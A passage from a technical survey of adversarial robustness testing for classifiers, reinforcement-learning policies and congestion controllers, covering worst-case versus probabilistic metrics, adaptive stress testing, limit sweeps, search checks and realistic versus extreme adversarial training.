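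For a system that acts over time, every step adds dimensions. The accumulating system has 100 dimensions, and its worst case of 100 is ten times the standard deviation of random runs, which is 10. Correlated noise narrows this gap because random pushes often keep the same sign for a while. If each perturbation has a correlation of 0.9 with the next, a constant push of typical size does only 2.4 times as much damage as the noise. A random baseline of independent draws can therefore exaggerate how unusual the adversary's result is.

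In *PRBench*, a benchmark of image classifiers, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of robustness. They attacked each network with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and separately added uniform noise. For one architecture on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the percentages correct were:

| Training | AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 |
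|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 97.6 | 47.1 |
| With random noise | 0.0 | 99.1 | 70.5 |
| With adversarial perturbations | 46.3 | 99.6 | 94.9 |

The noise columns include only images that the network originally classified correctly, so they are not directly comparable with the AutoAttack column. Even so, the gap between the noise and AutoAttack results is very large for the first two networks. Training with random noise left worst-case performance as bad as before, while adversarial training improved performance both under random noise and in the worst case.

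### Numbers between the average and the worst case

Several measures fill the gap. Applied to the accumulating system, they give:

| Measure | Distance from zero |
|---|---|
| Average over random runs | 8 |
| Weighted average, $q = 10$ | 20 |
| Level that at most 1% of random runs exceed | 26 |
| Average when noise leans slightly towards the attack ($\kappa = D^{1/4}$) | 30 |
| Weighted average, $q = 100$ | 56 |
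| Worst case | 100 |

The 1% level is an example of *probabilistic robustness*, which *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines as the probability that a perturbation drawn from a stated distribution does not cause an error. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) sets a tolerance $\rho$ and looks for the lowest loss level that at most a fraction $\rho$ of perturbations exceed. Lowering $\rho$ makes the requirement stricter. In *PRBench*, 95.0% of the images that the ordinary network classified correctly met a tolerance of 10% under noise of up to 0.03, and 89.8% met a tolerance of 1%.

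This number is easy to explain to an engineer as "at most one run in a hundred loses more than this". It is also easy to estimate by sampling unless $\rho$ is tiny. Supporting a claim of one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. The claim holds only for the chosen distribution. At a radius of 0.12, *PRBench*'s ordinary network was right on 47.1% of perturbations with uniform noise and 29.8% with Laplace noise, which produces more extreme values.

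The weighted averages come from Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*. If $J$ is a nonnegative loss, they compute

$$\left(\mathbb{E}\,[J(\delta)^q]\right)^{1/q}.$$

With $q = 1$, the measure is the ordinary average loss. Raising $q$ gives high losses more weight, and as $q$ grows without limit, the measure approaches the worst-case loss. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.453 at $q = 1$ to 0.841 at 10, 2.718 at 100 and 4.991 at 1,000. A direct attack found a loss of 18.142.

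Even $q = 1{,}000$ is therefore far from the worst case. If a single image had these last two figures, perturbations with a loss near 18 could occupy at most one part in $10^{560}$ of the allowed set. Ordinary random sampling would never find such a region, so Rice and colleagues used a method that gradually steers its samples towards high losses. With 500 ordinary random samples, their estimate at $q = 1{,}000$ was only 1.216.

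The weakness of $q$ is that it does not translate directly into a failure rate, and Robey and colleagues criticise it as hard to choose or interpret for that reason. It is more useful for comparing two systems under the same perturbations than for stating how safe either one is.

Rossolini starts from an attack that has already succeeded and asks how much noise it survives. Let $v$ be the attack's direction, scaled to length 1, and $D$ the number of input dimensions. He draws

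$$\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(\kappa v, I)$$

and rescales $\xi$ to the size of the original attack. The *concentration parameter* $\kappa$ sets how strongly the noise leans towards the attack. At $\kappa = 0$ the direction is random, and as $\kappa$ grows the perturbation turns into the attack itself. The average cosine of the angle between them is about $\kappa/\sqrt{D + \kappa^2}$. The share of draws that cause an error is the *directional perturbation risk*.

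Rossolini suggests $\kappa = D^{1/4}$ as a reference point, which is about 19 for his larger images and gives a cosine of about 0.05. He calls this choice convenient, not optimal. Images vulnerable at this setting still tend to be the ones vulnerable to purely random noise, but this tendency weakens quickly as $\kappa$ increases.

With a Euclidean limit of 2, projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the gradient in many small steps, fooled ResNet-50 on every image. At the reference concentration, only 6.9% of draws around its directions caused errors. For the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which fooled the network on 88.3% of images, this risk was 20.0%. It was 26.6% for an attack that Rossolini designed to succeed across a neighbourhood of directions, so PGD, the most successful attack, had found the narrowest weaknesses.

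His results for a limit of 8/255 on each pixel value look more dramatic, with a risk of 3.1% for PGD. Part of that drop comes from the rescaling. The largest of 150,528 Gaussian values is more than four times the typical one, so scaling the largest down to 8/255 gives the noise a much smaller Euclidean length than an attack that changes most pixel values by the full 8/255. The Euclidean figures avoid this problem.

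Directional risk is measured around one attack, so a different attack on the same system gives a different number. It would also need some adaptation for sequences, because adding independent noise to a smooth perturbation can break a smoothness limit. The tester would need to draw correlated noise that stays within the limit.

### Looking for the most likely failure

*Adaptive stress testing* uses a probability model of the disturbances instead of a fixed boundary between allowed and forbidden perturbations. The tester supplies the model, and the adversary looks for the most probable run that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that this matters because an adversary can almost always reach some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driver to avoid it.

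In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), the problem is to maximise a run's probability subject to its ending in a failure state. If $p(\delta_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability density of a disturbance in the current state, and only the disturbances are random, this amounts to

$$\max_\delta \sum_t \log p(\delta_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to failure.}$$

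A learning adversary needs some guidance before it finds its first failure. The standard reward, as *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes it, therefore has three parts: a constant for reaching a failure, a penalty for how far a run was from failure, and a term that favours likely disturbances. The paper's own version also rewards severity.

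When the disturbances are independent Gaussian noise, the log-probability falls in proportion to $\sum_t \delta_t^2$. The most likely failure is then the one that needs the least total effort, as measured by a whole-episode budget. For example, if the accumulating system receives noise with a standard deviation of 1 at each of 100 steps and fails if it ends at 20 or more, the most likely failing run has a disturbance of 0.2 at every step.

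That run doesn't give the probability of failure. The final position has a standard deviation of 10, so the system fails in 2.3% of runs. Those runs are noisy sequences with a slight upward drift, rather than a steady push of 0.2. Adaptive stress testing shows how a failure could plausibly happen, but the tester has to estimate its frequency separately.

The noise model also replaces the smoothness limit, because it determines how likely abrupt changes are. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent over time, so a wind that alternates between $+0.2$ and $-0.2$ is as likely as one that blows steadily at 0.2. To make abrupt reversals unlikely, the tester has to add correlation to the model, for instance by including the previous disturbance in the state.

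Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, in simulated encounters of two and three aircraft. They also searched for near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with its predecessor, TCAS. This excludes encounters in which both systems fail. A reference controller serves a similar purpose in tests of congestion control.

### Designing a sweep

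A single test says how a system performs at one point. To find out how performance changes with the adversary's freedom, the tester can run a sweep:

1. Choose one limit and at least five values for it, from zero to well beyond ordinary noise. Hold the other limits fixed.
2. At each value, run the system without perturbations, with random perturbations from a stated distribution, and with an adversary trained for that value.
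3. Rerun the most damaging sequences with new random seeds, so that luck does not inflate their scores.
4. Plot damage against the limit for the random and adversarial conditions, with the spread between runs.
5. Repeat the sweep for pairs of limits that may interact.

The difference between the clean and random results measures how much noise harms performance. Arranging the same amount of disturbance in the most harmful way does further harm, measured by the difference between the random and adversarial results.

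Pairs matter because one limit can hide another. Suppose a system adds up ten perturbations, and the sequence has to build up from zero. The worst cases are:

| Magnitude limit | Smoothness limit 0.1 | Smoothness limit 0.2 | Smoothness limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 11.0 | 19 |

With a smoothness limit of 0.1, raising the magnitude limit from 1 to 2 changes nothing, because the perturbation reaches only 1 by the end of the run. A tester who varied only the magnitude limit at that setting would conclude that the system tolerates large perturbations. At a smoothness limit of 1, the same increase nearly doubles the damage. Varying the limits together takes more computing time, since testing five values for each of two limits requires 25 trained adversaries, and adding a third limit raises that to 125.

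Two numbers commonly summarise a damage curve. The *breaking point* is the smallest value of the limit at which damage passes a stated threshold, such as a loss of 10 percentage points of utilisation. An incomplete search underestimates damage and so overestimates the breaking point. The *area under the curve* averages performance over the whole range of the limit.

The area under the reward curve may not show where a policy breaks down. One policy might keep its full reward up to a limit of 0.025 and then fall in a straight line to zero at 0.05, while another declines steadily from full reward to half at 0.05. Both have an area of 0.75 relative to perfect performance, although only the first fails completely within that range.

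### RoAd-RL's curves

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) present a library that runs such sweeps on learned policies. They trained six policies, using three algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC) on a simulated lunar lander and a simulated motorway. They then perturbed the policies' observations by at most 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 or 0.05. Combining the policies with different attacks and defences gave 192 configurations, each run for 600 episodes, for a total of 115,200 episodes.

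They report the area under the curve of reward against the limit, divided by the area for the unattacked policy, so that 1 means no loss. For the lunar lander without a defence, the results were:

| Policy | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |

JSMA is an attack that alters only the two most influential of the eight readings at each iteration.

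SAC scored 0.590 under PGD, the lowest score without a defence, even though its adversary was more tightly limited than DQN's. The limit applies to each reading separately for DQN, but to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation for SAC. At a limit of 0.05, DQN's adversary could use a perturbation of length 0.14, nearly three times the length allowed against SAC.

Mohan and colleagues attribute PPO's scores above 1 to a policy that was weak to begin with, which small perturbations sometimes helped by accident. Dividing by a low clean reward also magnifies any change. With one defence, PPO's score fell to about $-17$, which can't usefully be read as a share of performance. Reporting the rewards alongside the ratio would avoid this problem.

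On the motorway, PPO scored exactly 1.000 under every combination of attack and defence, including defences that badly disrupted SAC. This is most likely because the policy hardly used its observations. A policy that always takes the same action is perfectly robust to input perturbations, even if it drives badly.

The spacing of the limits also affects the score. With straight lines between the tested values, the results at 0.025 and 0.05 determine 65% of the area, so the ratio reflects little of the behaviour under very small perturbations. Mohan and colleagues do not report breaking points, and their benchmark has no random-noise condition, so it can't show how much of SAC's 41% loss would have occurred under random noise.

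A defence that averages the last three observations raised SAC's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. But the attack perturbs each observation before the defence acts, without accounting for the averaging. Averaging reduces a perturbation that alternates in sign to a third of its size or less and leaves a constant one unchanged. An adversary optimised against the policy and the defence together could use perturbations that change more slowly and might cause much of the damage that averaging now prevents.

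### Whether regimes have natural boundaries

Labels such as "mild" and "severe" are often just convenient points on a smooth curve. But some systems have a threshold at which their behaviour changes, as has been proven for congestion control.

In *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control*, Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan (2022) studied controllers that try to keep delay within bounds, such as Vegas and BBR. On a steady link, the delay under such a controller settles into a narrow range. Real networks add *jitter*, which is variation in delay not caused by congestion. They proved that if the jitter can exceed twice the width of that range, some patterns of jitter cause starvation, where one of two connections sharing a link gets almost no throughput compared with the other.

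The controller uses the delay it measures to estimate how fast it can send. If that delay settles into nearly the same narrow range on slow and fast links, a little jitter can make one look like the other. An adversary can then give one connection the delays of a slow link and the other the delays of a fast one, and each controller responds correctly to the delays it measures.

For a controller whose delay settles between 10 and 12 milliseconds, the range is 2 milliseconds wide and the threshold is 4 milliseconds. A sweep of jitter for this controller should have several values on each side of the threshold, because the theorem does not guarantee fairness below it. The sweep should also include at least two connections, since a connection that is alone on the link cannot starve in this sense.

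The threshold depends on the controller. A design that lets delay vary over 10 milliseconds has a threshold of 20, so the same 8 milliseconds of jitter is beyond the threshold for one controller and within it for another. Testers therefore can't use such a threshold to define a common regime for comparing controllers. They need limits based on measured noise, and can then report where each controller's threshold falls relative to those limits.

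Other apparent boundaries come from the test. In the table of paired limits, damage stops growing once the smoothness limit prevents the perturbation from reaching its full size before the run ends. A longer run would change where that plateau begins. The tester should repeat the sweep with a different run length before treating a bend in a damage curve as a property of the system.

### Checking for an incomplete search

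Flat damage curves need the most scrutiny because, under the definitions in *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), a failed attack means only that nobody has found an error yet. Several checks can expose a poor search, but none can prove that a search was complete.

The easiest check is to look for damage that falls as a limit loosens, as it did when Liang and colleagues relaxed the smoothness limit on their attacks against a walking robot. Such a drop shows that the search missed a stronger attack, because any sequence allowed under the tighter limit is still allowed under the looser one. A tester can prevent these drops by starting each search from the best sequence found under the next tighter limit. This improves the curve of damage against the limit but removes the warning sign, so it is worth running some searches from scratch too.

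Replaying attacks built for other systems is another check that takes little compute. In CCLab's bandwidth test, it showed that four of the six dedicated searches had missed stronger attacks. Simple handmade sequences, such as a constant push or a steady ramp, serve the same purpose.

Comparing attack methods can also show that one of them falls short of the worst case. In RoAd-RL, one-step FGSM did more damage to DQN than ten-step PGD, although both attacks have the same limit and PGD could in principle have produced the same perturbations. Mohan and colleagues take this to mean that a single step is enough to cross the policy's sensitive decision boundaries. But each PGD step is by default a tenth of the limit, so PGD moves a reading by the full amount only if all ten steps go in the same direction, while FGSM always uses the full amount. Both attacks also try to disturb the current decision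 rather than the reward for the whole run, so a perturbation that disturbs the decision more need not do more damage.

Restarting the search from different random points helps when success depends partly on luck. If one run has a 5% chance of finding a failure, five runs all miss it 77% of the time, and 100 runs all miss it less than 1% of the time. Restarts don't help if the method can't reach the failure from any starting point.

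In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025) took 18 images on which their own attack had succeeded and AutoAttack had failed, then ran AutoAttack 100 more times on each with new random seeds. On 8 of the images, AutoAttack succeeded in 5% to 47% of runs. It never succeeded on the other 10, so a tester who relied on restarts would have counted those 10 as robust.

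Their attack works in cycles of 30 steps. For the first third of each cycle, the perturbation may exceed the limit $\varepsilon$, by up to 50% in the first cycle. This allowance halves with every cycle. After that third, the attack returns to the original limit, and two thirds of the way through the cycle, it briefly tightens the limit to help the search escape a poor solution. The attack clips each candidate to the original limit before checking whether the candidate succeeds, so every reported success is admissible.

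Relaxation helps because a search confined to the allowed set can get stuck where every small change makes the attack worse. Temporarily leaving that set can help it escape. The method found more failures than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 image classifiers trained to resist attacks, using about 1/38 of the forward computation. The improvement was usually under 0.3 percentage points, so AutoAttack's scores for these models were only slightly too high.

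Pan and colleagues also ran their attack without the relaxation. Accuracy under attack on the three most robust CIFAR-10 models was then 0.12 to 0.27 points higher, which made the attack no stronger than AutoAttack. The relaxation therefore accounts for the whole gain over AutoAttack on those models.

The same idea could help with sequences, where a smoothness limit can stop a search from moving from a harmless perturbation to a damaging one. The tester would have to use the interval calculation to bring each relaxed sequence back within the limit before measuring its damage.

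## What realistic and extreme tests each reveal and miss

The tester has to decide which conditions an adversary may search. Some researchers want those conditions to stay close to what systems encounter in practice, while others want tests to go well beyond that.

### The case for realism

Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, studied programs that classify network traffic, for example so that an operator can give online games the fastest route. They argue that training a classifier on inputs it will never encounter is wasteful and can make it less accurate on ordinary traffic. An attack on the classifier's inputs might produce an impossible sequence, such as a computer acknowledging a packet before anyone sent it. It might also ruin the traffic it disguises. For example, delaying an internet call's packets until they resemble web browsing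 could fool the classifier but would make the call unusable.

Conditions that no system could handle cause a different problem. If every action ends in a crash, every action earns about the same large penalty, and a learning policy gets no information about which action was better. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, argue that this pushes driving policies towards excessive caution. They therefore want a training scenario $\phi$ to satisfy

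$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi, \phi) \ge R_{\text{safe}},$$

where $R(\pi, \phi)$ is the return that driving policy $\pi$ earns in the scenario. At least one policy must be able to get through it safely. Realistic traffic does not guarantee this, because another driver's manoeuvre can be entirely plausible and still leave no way to avoid a collision.

Nobody can try every policy, so Mei and colleagues use a rule-based expert driver to train their scenario generator to favor some scenarios over others. This may exclude scenarios that a better driver would survive. Their method needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the methods they compared it with, and the resulting policies had fewer collisions in both normal and adversarial traffic. The method also matches scenarios to the policy's current ability, so the reduction in training steps reflects both this matching and the use of the expert driver.

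### The case for coverage

Recordings contain only conditions that occurred where somebody was measuring. Ahmed and colleagues point out that recorded and handmade tests cover a tiny fraction of the conditions a network protocol may face. They consider adversarial conditions useful "independent of whether similar environments currently appear in deployment", because protocols are infrastructure and must work almost everywhere. The Linux kernel faults found with AdvNet support their argument.

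In an even clearer example, AdvNet found a weakness in DChannel just outside the range of conditions that other researchers had tested. DChannel splits a connection between a high-bandwidth path and a low-latency path. The earlier tests had found no problem when it ran with Cubic. But when packets took 120 milliseconds to cross the high-bandwidth path and 3 milliseconds to cross the low-latency path, DChannel achieved only about a third of the throughput of the high-bandwidth path alone. DChannel sent small early packets over the low-latency path, so Cubic set its retransmission timer too short for the high-bandwidth path. Cubic then treated late packets as lost and reduced its sending rate. When Ahmed and colleagues cut the high-bandwidth path's round-trip time to below 200 milliseconds, closer to the earlier tests, DChannel again outperformed that path alone.

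Coverage also matters when developers update software. If a change is not supposed to affect performance, any slowdown is a fault, even in rare conditions, so a tester has less reason to ask how often those conditions occur.

In driving, dangerous events are possible but rare. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) notes that uneventful journeys dominate driving logs, and proposes a compromise between realism and coverage. If a traffic model gives behaviour $y$ the probability $p_{\text{traffic}}(y)$, the adversary should choose it with probability

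$$p_{\text{adv}}(y) \propto p_{\text{traffic}}(y)\, e^{-R(y)/\tau}.$$

Here $R(y)$ is the return that the driving policy earns when it meets $y$, and $\tau$ sets how closely the adversary keeps to ordinary traffic. Suppose a dangerous cut-in makes up 0.1% of traffic and reduces the policy's return from 10 to 0. At $\tau = 5$ it makes up 0.7% of the adversary's choices, and at $\tau = 1$ it makes up 96%. The formula can make rare behaviour common but cannot add behaviour that has zero probability under the traffic model.

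### Impossible, unavoidable and unrecorded

People use "unrealistic" to mean at least three things. An input may be impossible, like the acknowledgement that comes before its packet. A failure may be unavoidable, like a crash that no driver could prevent. Or a condition may be missing from the records, like DChannel's slow path in the earlier tests.

People who favor realistic tests mostly object to inputs that could not occur and failures that no controller could avoid, while those who favor broader coverage want to test conditions missing from recorded data. AdvNet keeps bandwidth and latency within fixed ranges and scores each controller against a reference, so its developers' case for coverage does not depend on tests that no controller could pass. Ahmed and colleagues also describe adversarial and realistic tests as complementary.

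Preparing a system for conditions that have never been recorded may make it perform worse in ordinary ones, but even impossible inputs might expose important weaknesses. Training experiments provide evidence on both points.

### Retraining Orca on adversarial traces

Chen and colleagues tried to make Orca more robust with the bandwidth traces that CCLab had generated. They started from the trained controller, left its reward unchanged, and continued training on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial traces. With adversarial traces making up 20% of the mixture, the results were:

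| Test traces | Utilisation before (%) | Utilisation after (%) | Queuing delay before (ms) | Queuing delay after (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial trace | 85.49 | 91.66 | 61.54 | 57.83 |
| Random traces | 95.58 | 94.65 | 12.65 | 12.86 |
| Simulated traces | 94.11 | 95.12 | 14.18 | 21.03 |
| Recorded traces | 83.21 | 83.89 | 29.41 | 30.09 |

Utilisation on the adversarial trace rose by about six points and changed by roughly one point or less elsewhere. The main drawback in this table is that queuing delay rose by almost half on the simulated traces.

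Chen and colleagues also varied the share of adversarial traces:

| Adversarial share | Utilisation, random traces (%) | Queuing delay, random traces (ms) | Utilisation, adversarial trace (%) | Queuing delay, adversarial trace (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.58 | 12.65 | 85.49 | 61.54 |
| 10% | 82.32 | 7.73 | 80.11 | 33.50 |
| 20% | 90.82 | 8.70 | 91.66 | 57.83 |
| 50% | 69.59 | 6.57 | 88.74 | 41.00 |
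| 80% | 33.72 | 2.97 | 90.35 | 39.03 |
| 100% | 34.15 | 4.00 | 57.23 | 18.66 |

The two tables give different utilisations for the random traces at a share of 20%, 94.65% in the first and 90.82% in the second, although their figures for the adversarial trace are identical. The six-point gain came with a loss on random traces of about one point if the first table is right, or almost five if the second is.

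With an 80% share of adversarial traces, Orca left two thirds of the capacity unused on random traces and kept its queues almost empty. This is the overcaution that supporters of realism warn about, and it is the best evidence in these experiments against simply adding more extreme conditions. But a 20% share did far less harm, so the problem depended on the share of adversarial traces, and realistic limits alone would not prevent it.

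The pattern is also erratic. As the share rises from 20% to 80%, delay on the adversarial trace improves but utilisation is highest at 20%, although Chen and colleagues write that both improve consistently. A share of 10% made Orca worse on the adversarial trace than it was originally, and training on only adversarial traces made it much worse still. Chance differences between training runs could explain some of this, and the published results include no measure of spread.

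It is also unclear how general the improvement is. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they kept the test trace out of training, or report training a fresh adversary against the new Orca. At a share of 80%, Orca used 90% of the capacity on the adversarial trace but only 34% on random traces that obeyed the same limits, which suggests that it had adapted to particular traces. A control given the same amount of extra training without adversarial traces would have helped isolate their effect.

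Adversarial training does not have to make a policy drive overly cautiously. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) trained a driving policy on a curriculum of scenarios from an adjustable generator. In replays of normal traffic, this policy completed 77% of its route on average, compared with 67% for a policy trained with CAT, an older adversarial method, and it also drove faster. Because both policies had adversarial training, the comparison shows that the choice of scenarios matters, but not that such training has no effect on normal driving performance.

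### Hardening with impossible attacks

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) compares training on realistic attacks with training on unrealistic ones, which the Orca experiment did not do. It covers classifiers of text, network traffic and computer programs. Training on unrealistic attacks would save a lot of time if it worked as well, because the realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to generate an example.

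For text, the unrealistic attack changed letters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. For traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, the unrealistic attack altered statistics such as the number of bytes sent without keeping them consistent with one another. For malware, it altered the classifier's inputs, while the realistic attack edited the program and checked that it still ran. The table gives the percentage of realistic attacks that each classifier handled correctly:

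| Task | No hardening | Unrealistic hardening | Realistic hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Botnet traffic (Neris data) | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

The botnet result is strong evidence that training on impossible inputs can be useful. None of the unrealistic examples satisfied the known constraints on traffic data, yet training on them protected the classifier completely against the realistic attack. Both attacks relied mainly on changing the number of bytes sent from one port, so training against either one addressed the same weakness.

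Training on unrealistic examples helped only partly for text and hardly at all for malware. Generating four times as many of these examples made no difference in either task. One of the unrealistic malware attacks obeyed every constraint the researchers had written down, so satisfying a list of constraints was not enough.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples help when they resemble realistic ones in direction, size and the features they change. This fits the botnet and malware results, but direction cannot be the whole explanation. Realistic and unrealistic attacks changed the data in similar directions for both text and botnets, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet the protection was partial for text and complete for botnets. The malware experiment also doesn't separate the effect of realism from that of size, because the realistic changes were about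 2,000 times as large as the unrealistic ones on the researchers' scale.

### PANTS and newer malware tests

PANTS generates attacks that real traffic could contain. An ordinary attack first finds harmful changes to the classifier's inputs. A constraint solver then searches for a sequence of packets that produces the most important of those changes while staying within the limits. In one version, the attacker may delay traffic by up to 20% of its original duration, add dummy data to 20% of the packets and insert 20 new packets.

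Jin and Apostolaki trained classifiers with examples from PANTS and with examples from PGD, a gradient-based attack whose examples need not correspond to any real traffic. Replacing the training data with PGD examples made the classifiers more robust but less accurate on ordinary traffic. Adding PGD examples to the original data preserved accuracy but did not improve robustness. Adding PANTS examples improved robustness by 52.7% on average across three attack methods, with little loss of accuracy. The largest visible drop in accuracy was among classifiers that detect encrypted private-network traffic, where the lowest accuracy fell from 89.0% to 86.0%.

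These results are stronger evidence that impossible examples can be wasteful than that they do harm. The PGD examples reduced accuracy when they replaced the original data but not when the researchers added them to it, so the training procedure may explain the drop.

Realism was not enough to improve robustness much either. Synthetic traffic that closely imitated the original data, generated without an adversary, hardly improved it. Examples from Amoeba, a learning adversary under the same limits as PANTS, improved it by only 21.8% on average. Jin and Apostolaki suggest that Amoeba keeps exploiting one weakness instead of finding new ones.

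Training with PANTS also helped against attackers with more freedom than the one used in training. One classifier was 72% more robust than its original version against an attacker that had twice the allowances and could also split packets. So a developer may not need to predict a future attack's exact limits.

However, such generalisation is not guaranteed. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested a malware detector that its operators update as malware changes. The detector converts each program into an image. One attack, PGD, slightly changes every pixel, even if the result no longer corresponds to a working program. The other, MalGuise, rewrites parts of the program without changing what it does. The original detector missed all the malware altered by PGD and 13% of that altered by MalGuise.

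Training against PGD greatly reduced PGD's success but gave no consistent protection against MalGuise. Training against MalGuise reduced MalGuise's success to between 3% and 5%, but PGD still succeeded every time. Li and colleagues conclude that a detector can be called robust only against a particular threat.

Changing only the magnitude limit used in training also made a large difference. When Li and colleagues allowed PGD to change each pixel by up to 8/255, it succeeded 70% of the time against the best detectors trained at 2/255 and 9% of the time against those trained at 8/255. Both figures are for a 2% false-alarm rate on harmless programs. However, the detectors trained at 8/255 found 10% to 16% less unaltered malware than the original detector.

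Realistic training can also reduce detection of unaltered malware, which fell by 32% to 44% when the researchers used MalGuise to alter both the older and the newer malware in the training data. Altering only the newer malware reduced it by at most 4% and gave nearly the same protection. Across these studies, how much a perturbation helped in training depended on whether it exploited the same weakness as the test attacks, which is more likely, but not guaranteed, when the perturbation is realistic.

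### Three claims that need different tests

The results also restrict what a tester can conclude from a single set of limits. To claim that a system tolerates specified noise, a tester needs an adversary whose limits come from measured errors or an instrument's specification. A failure in this test is serious because errors of that size occur in normal use. A pass does not show how the system handles larger errors or changes in the environment.

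To show that a system resists plausible adverse conditions, a test must constrain the adversary with limits taken from recorded environments. It must also compare the system with a reference, to exclude failures that no system could avoid. Such a test can find harmful arrangements of ordinary values that the recordings don't contain. It misses conditions beyond the recorded limits, such as those that slowed DChannel.

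To *find a breaking point*, the tester has to loosen the limits until the system fails, even if no one has recorded such conditions. The result shows how far normal operation is from failure and may expose a fault worth fixing. It doesn't show how often failures will happen.

### A test plan that uses all three

Suppose a team has written a new version of a congestion controller for mobile networks. Before testing, the team decides that losing 10 percentage points of utilisation counts as a failure. Each run lasts 30 seconds, and the adversary acts every 100 milliseconds. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

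| Part | What the adversary changes | Limits | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Reading of the minimum round-trip time | Error within ±3%; change of at most 1 point per step; mean error within ±0.5% over any 100 steps | The same controller with correct readings |
| Adverse conditions | Bandwidth | 2 to 80 Mbps; change of at most 15 Mbps per step; average change of at most 4 Mbps over any 10 steps; mean of 25 to 45 Mbps over the run | The better of the old version and Cubic on the same trace |
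| Breaking point | Bandwidth | The same, but with both limits on change multiplied by 2, 3, 4 and 5 | The same as for adverse conditions |

The team bases the noise limits on measured errors and the bandwidth limits on recorded mobile links. In each case, it sets the limits so that 99% of recorded runs satisfy all of them together. In the third part, the team loosens both limits on change at the same time, so that neither hides the effect of loosening the other.

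The damage is the utilisation lost relative to the reference. The team discards any run in which the new version has shorter queues than the reference, because the new version may have traded throughput for lower delay.

For every set of limits, the team runs three separate searches of 500 candidate sequences each, and tests 500 random sequences drawn within the same limits. It reports the average and the worst of the random results. It then reruns the most damaging sequences 20 times and reports the average and spread of those reruns.

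The noise part needs 1,500 runs for the searches and 500 for the random baseline. The other two parts need 30,000 runs because they cover five sets of limits and each sequence runs on three controllers. The 32,000 runs take about 267 hours, or 13 hours on 20 machines, not counting the final reruns.

Suppose the worst loss in the noise part is 1.5 points, compared with 1.0 for the worst random sequence. The team can then report that three searches of 500 sequences found no loss above 1.5 points within the stated noise limits. The bandwidth results, in percentage points of utilisation lost, are:

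| Limits on change, relative to recorded links | Random, average | Random, worst | Adversary, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 11 | 21 |

The first row supports the claim about plausible adverse conditions. The new version scored up to 6 points lower than a reference on the same trace. That gap is worth investigating but is below the team's threshold.

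The later rows show that the breaking point is at most three times the recorded limits on change. It may be lower, because the searches at one and two times the limits could have missed something. The loss found at four times the limits must be too low, because the trace that caused the 14-point loss is also allowed there. The team should replay that trace and search again. Testing with random sequences alone would have put the breaking point at about five times the recorded limits.

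The report should include every number in the plan, the search algorithm, the sequences and the source of the recordings. It should also give the step length and the length of each averaging window.

If the team trains the controller on the damaging traces, it should repeat all three parts with new adversaries, because good results on the old traces may only mean that the controller has learned those traces. The team should also retest the controller on the ordinary recorded traces and check both utilisation and delay, in case it has become as cautious as Orca did when adversarial traces dominated its training.
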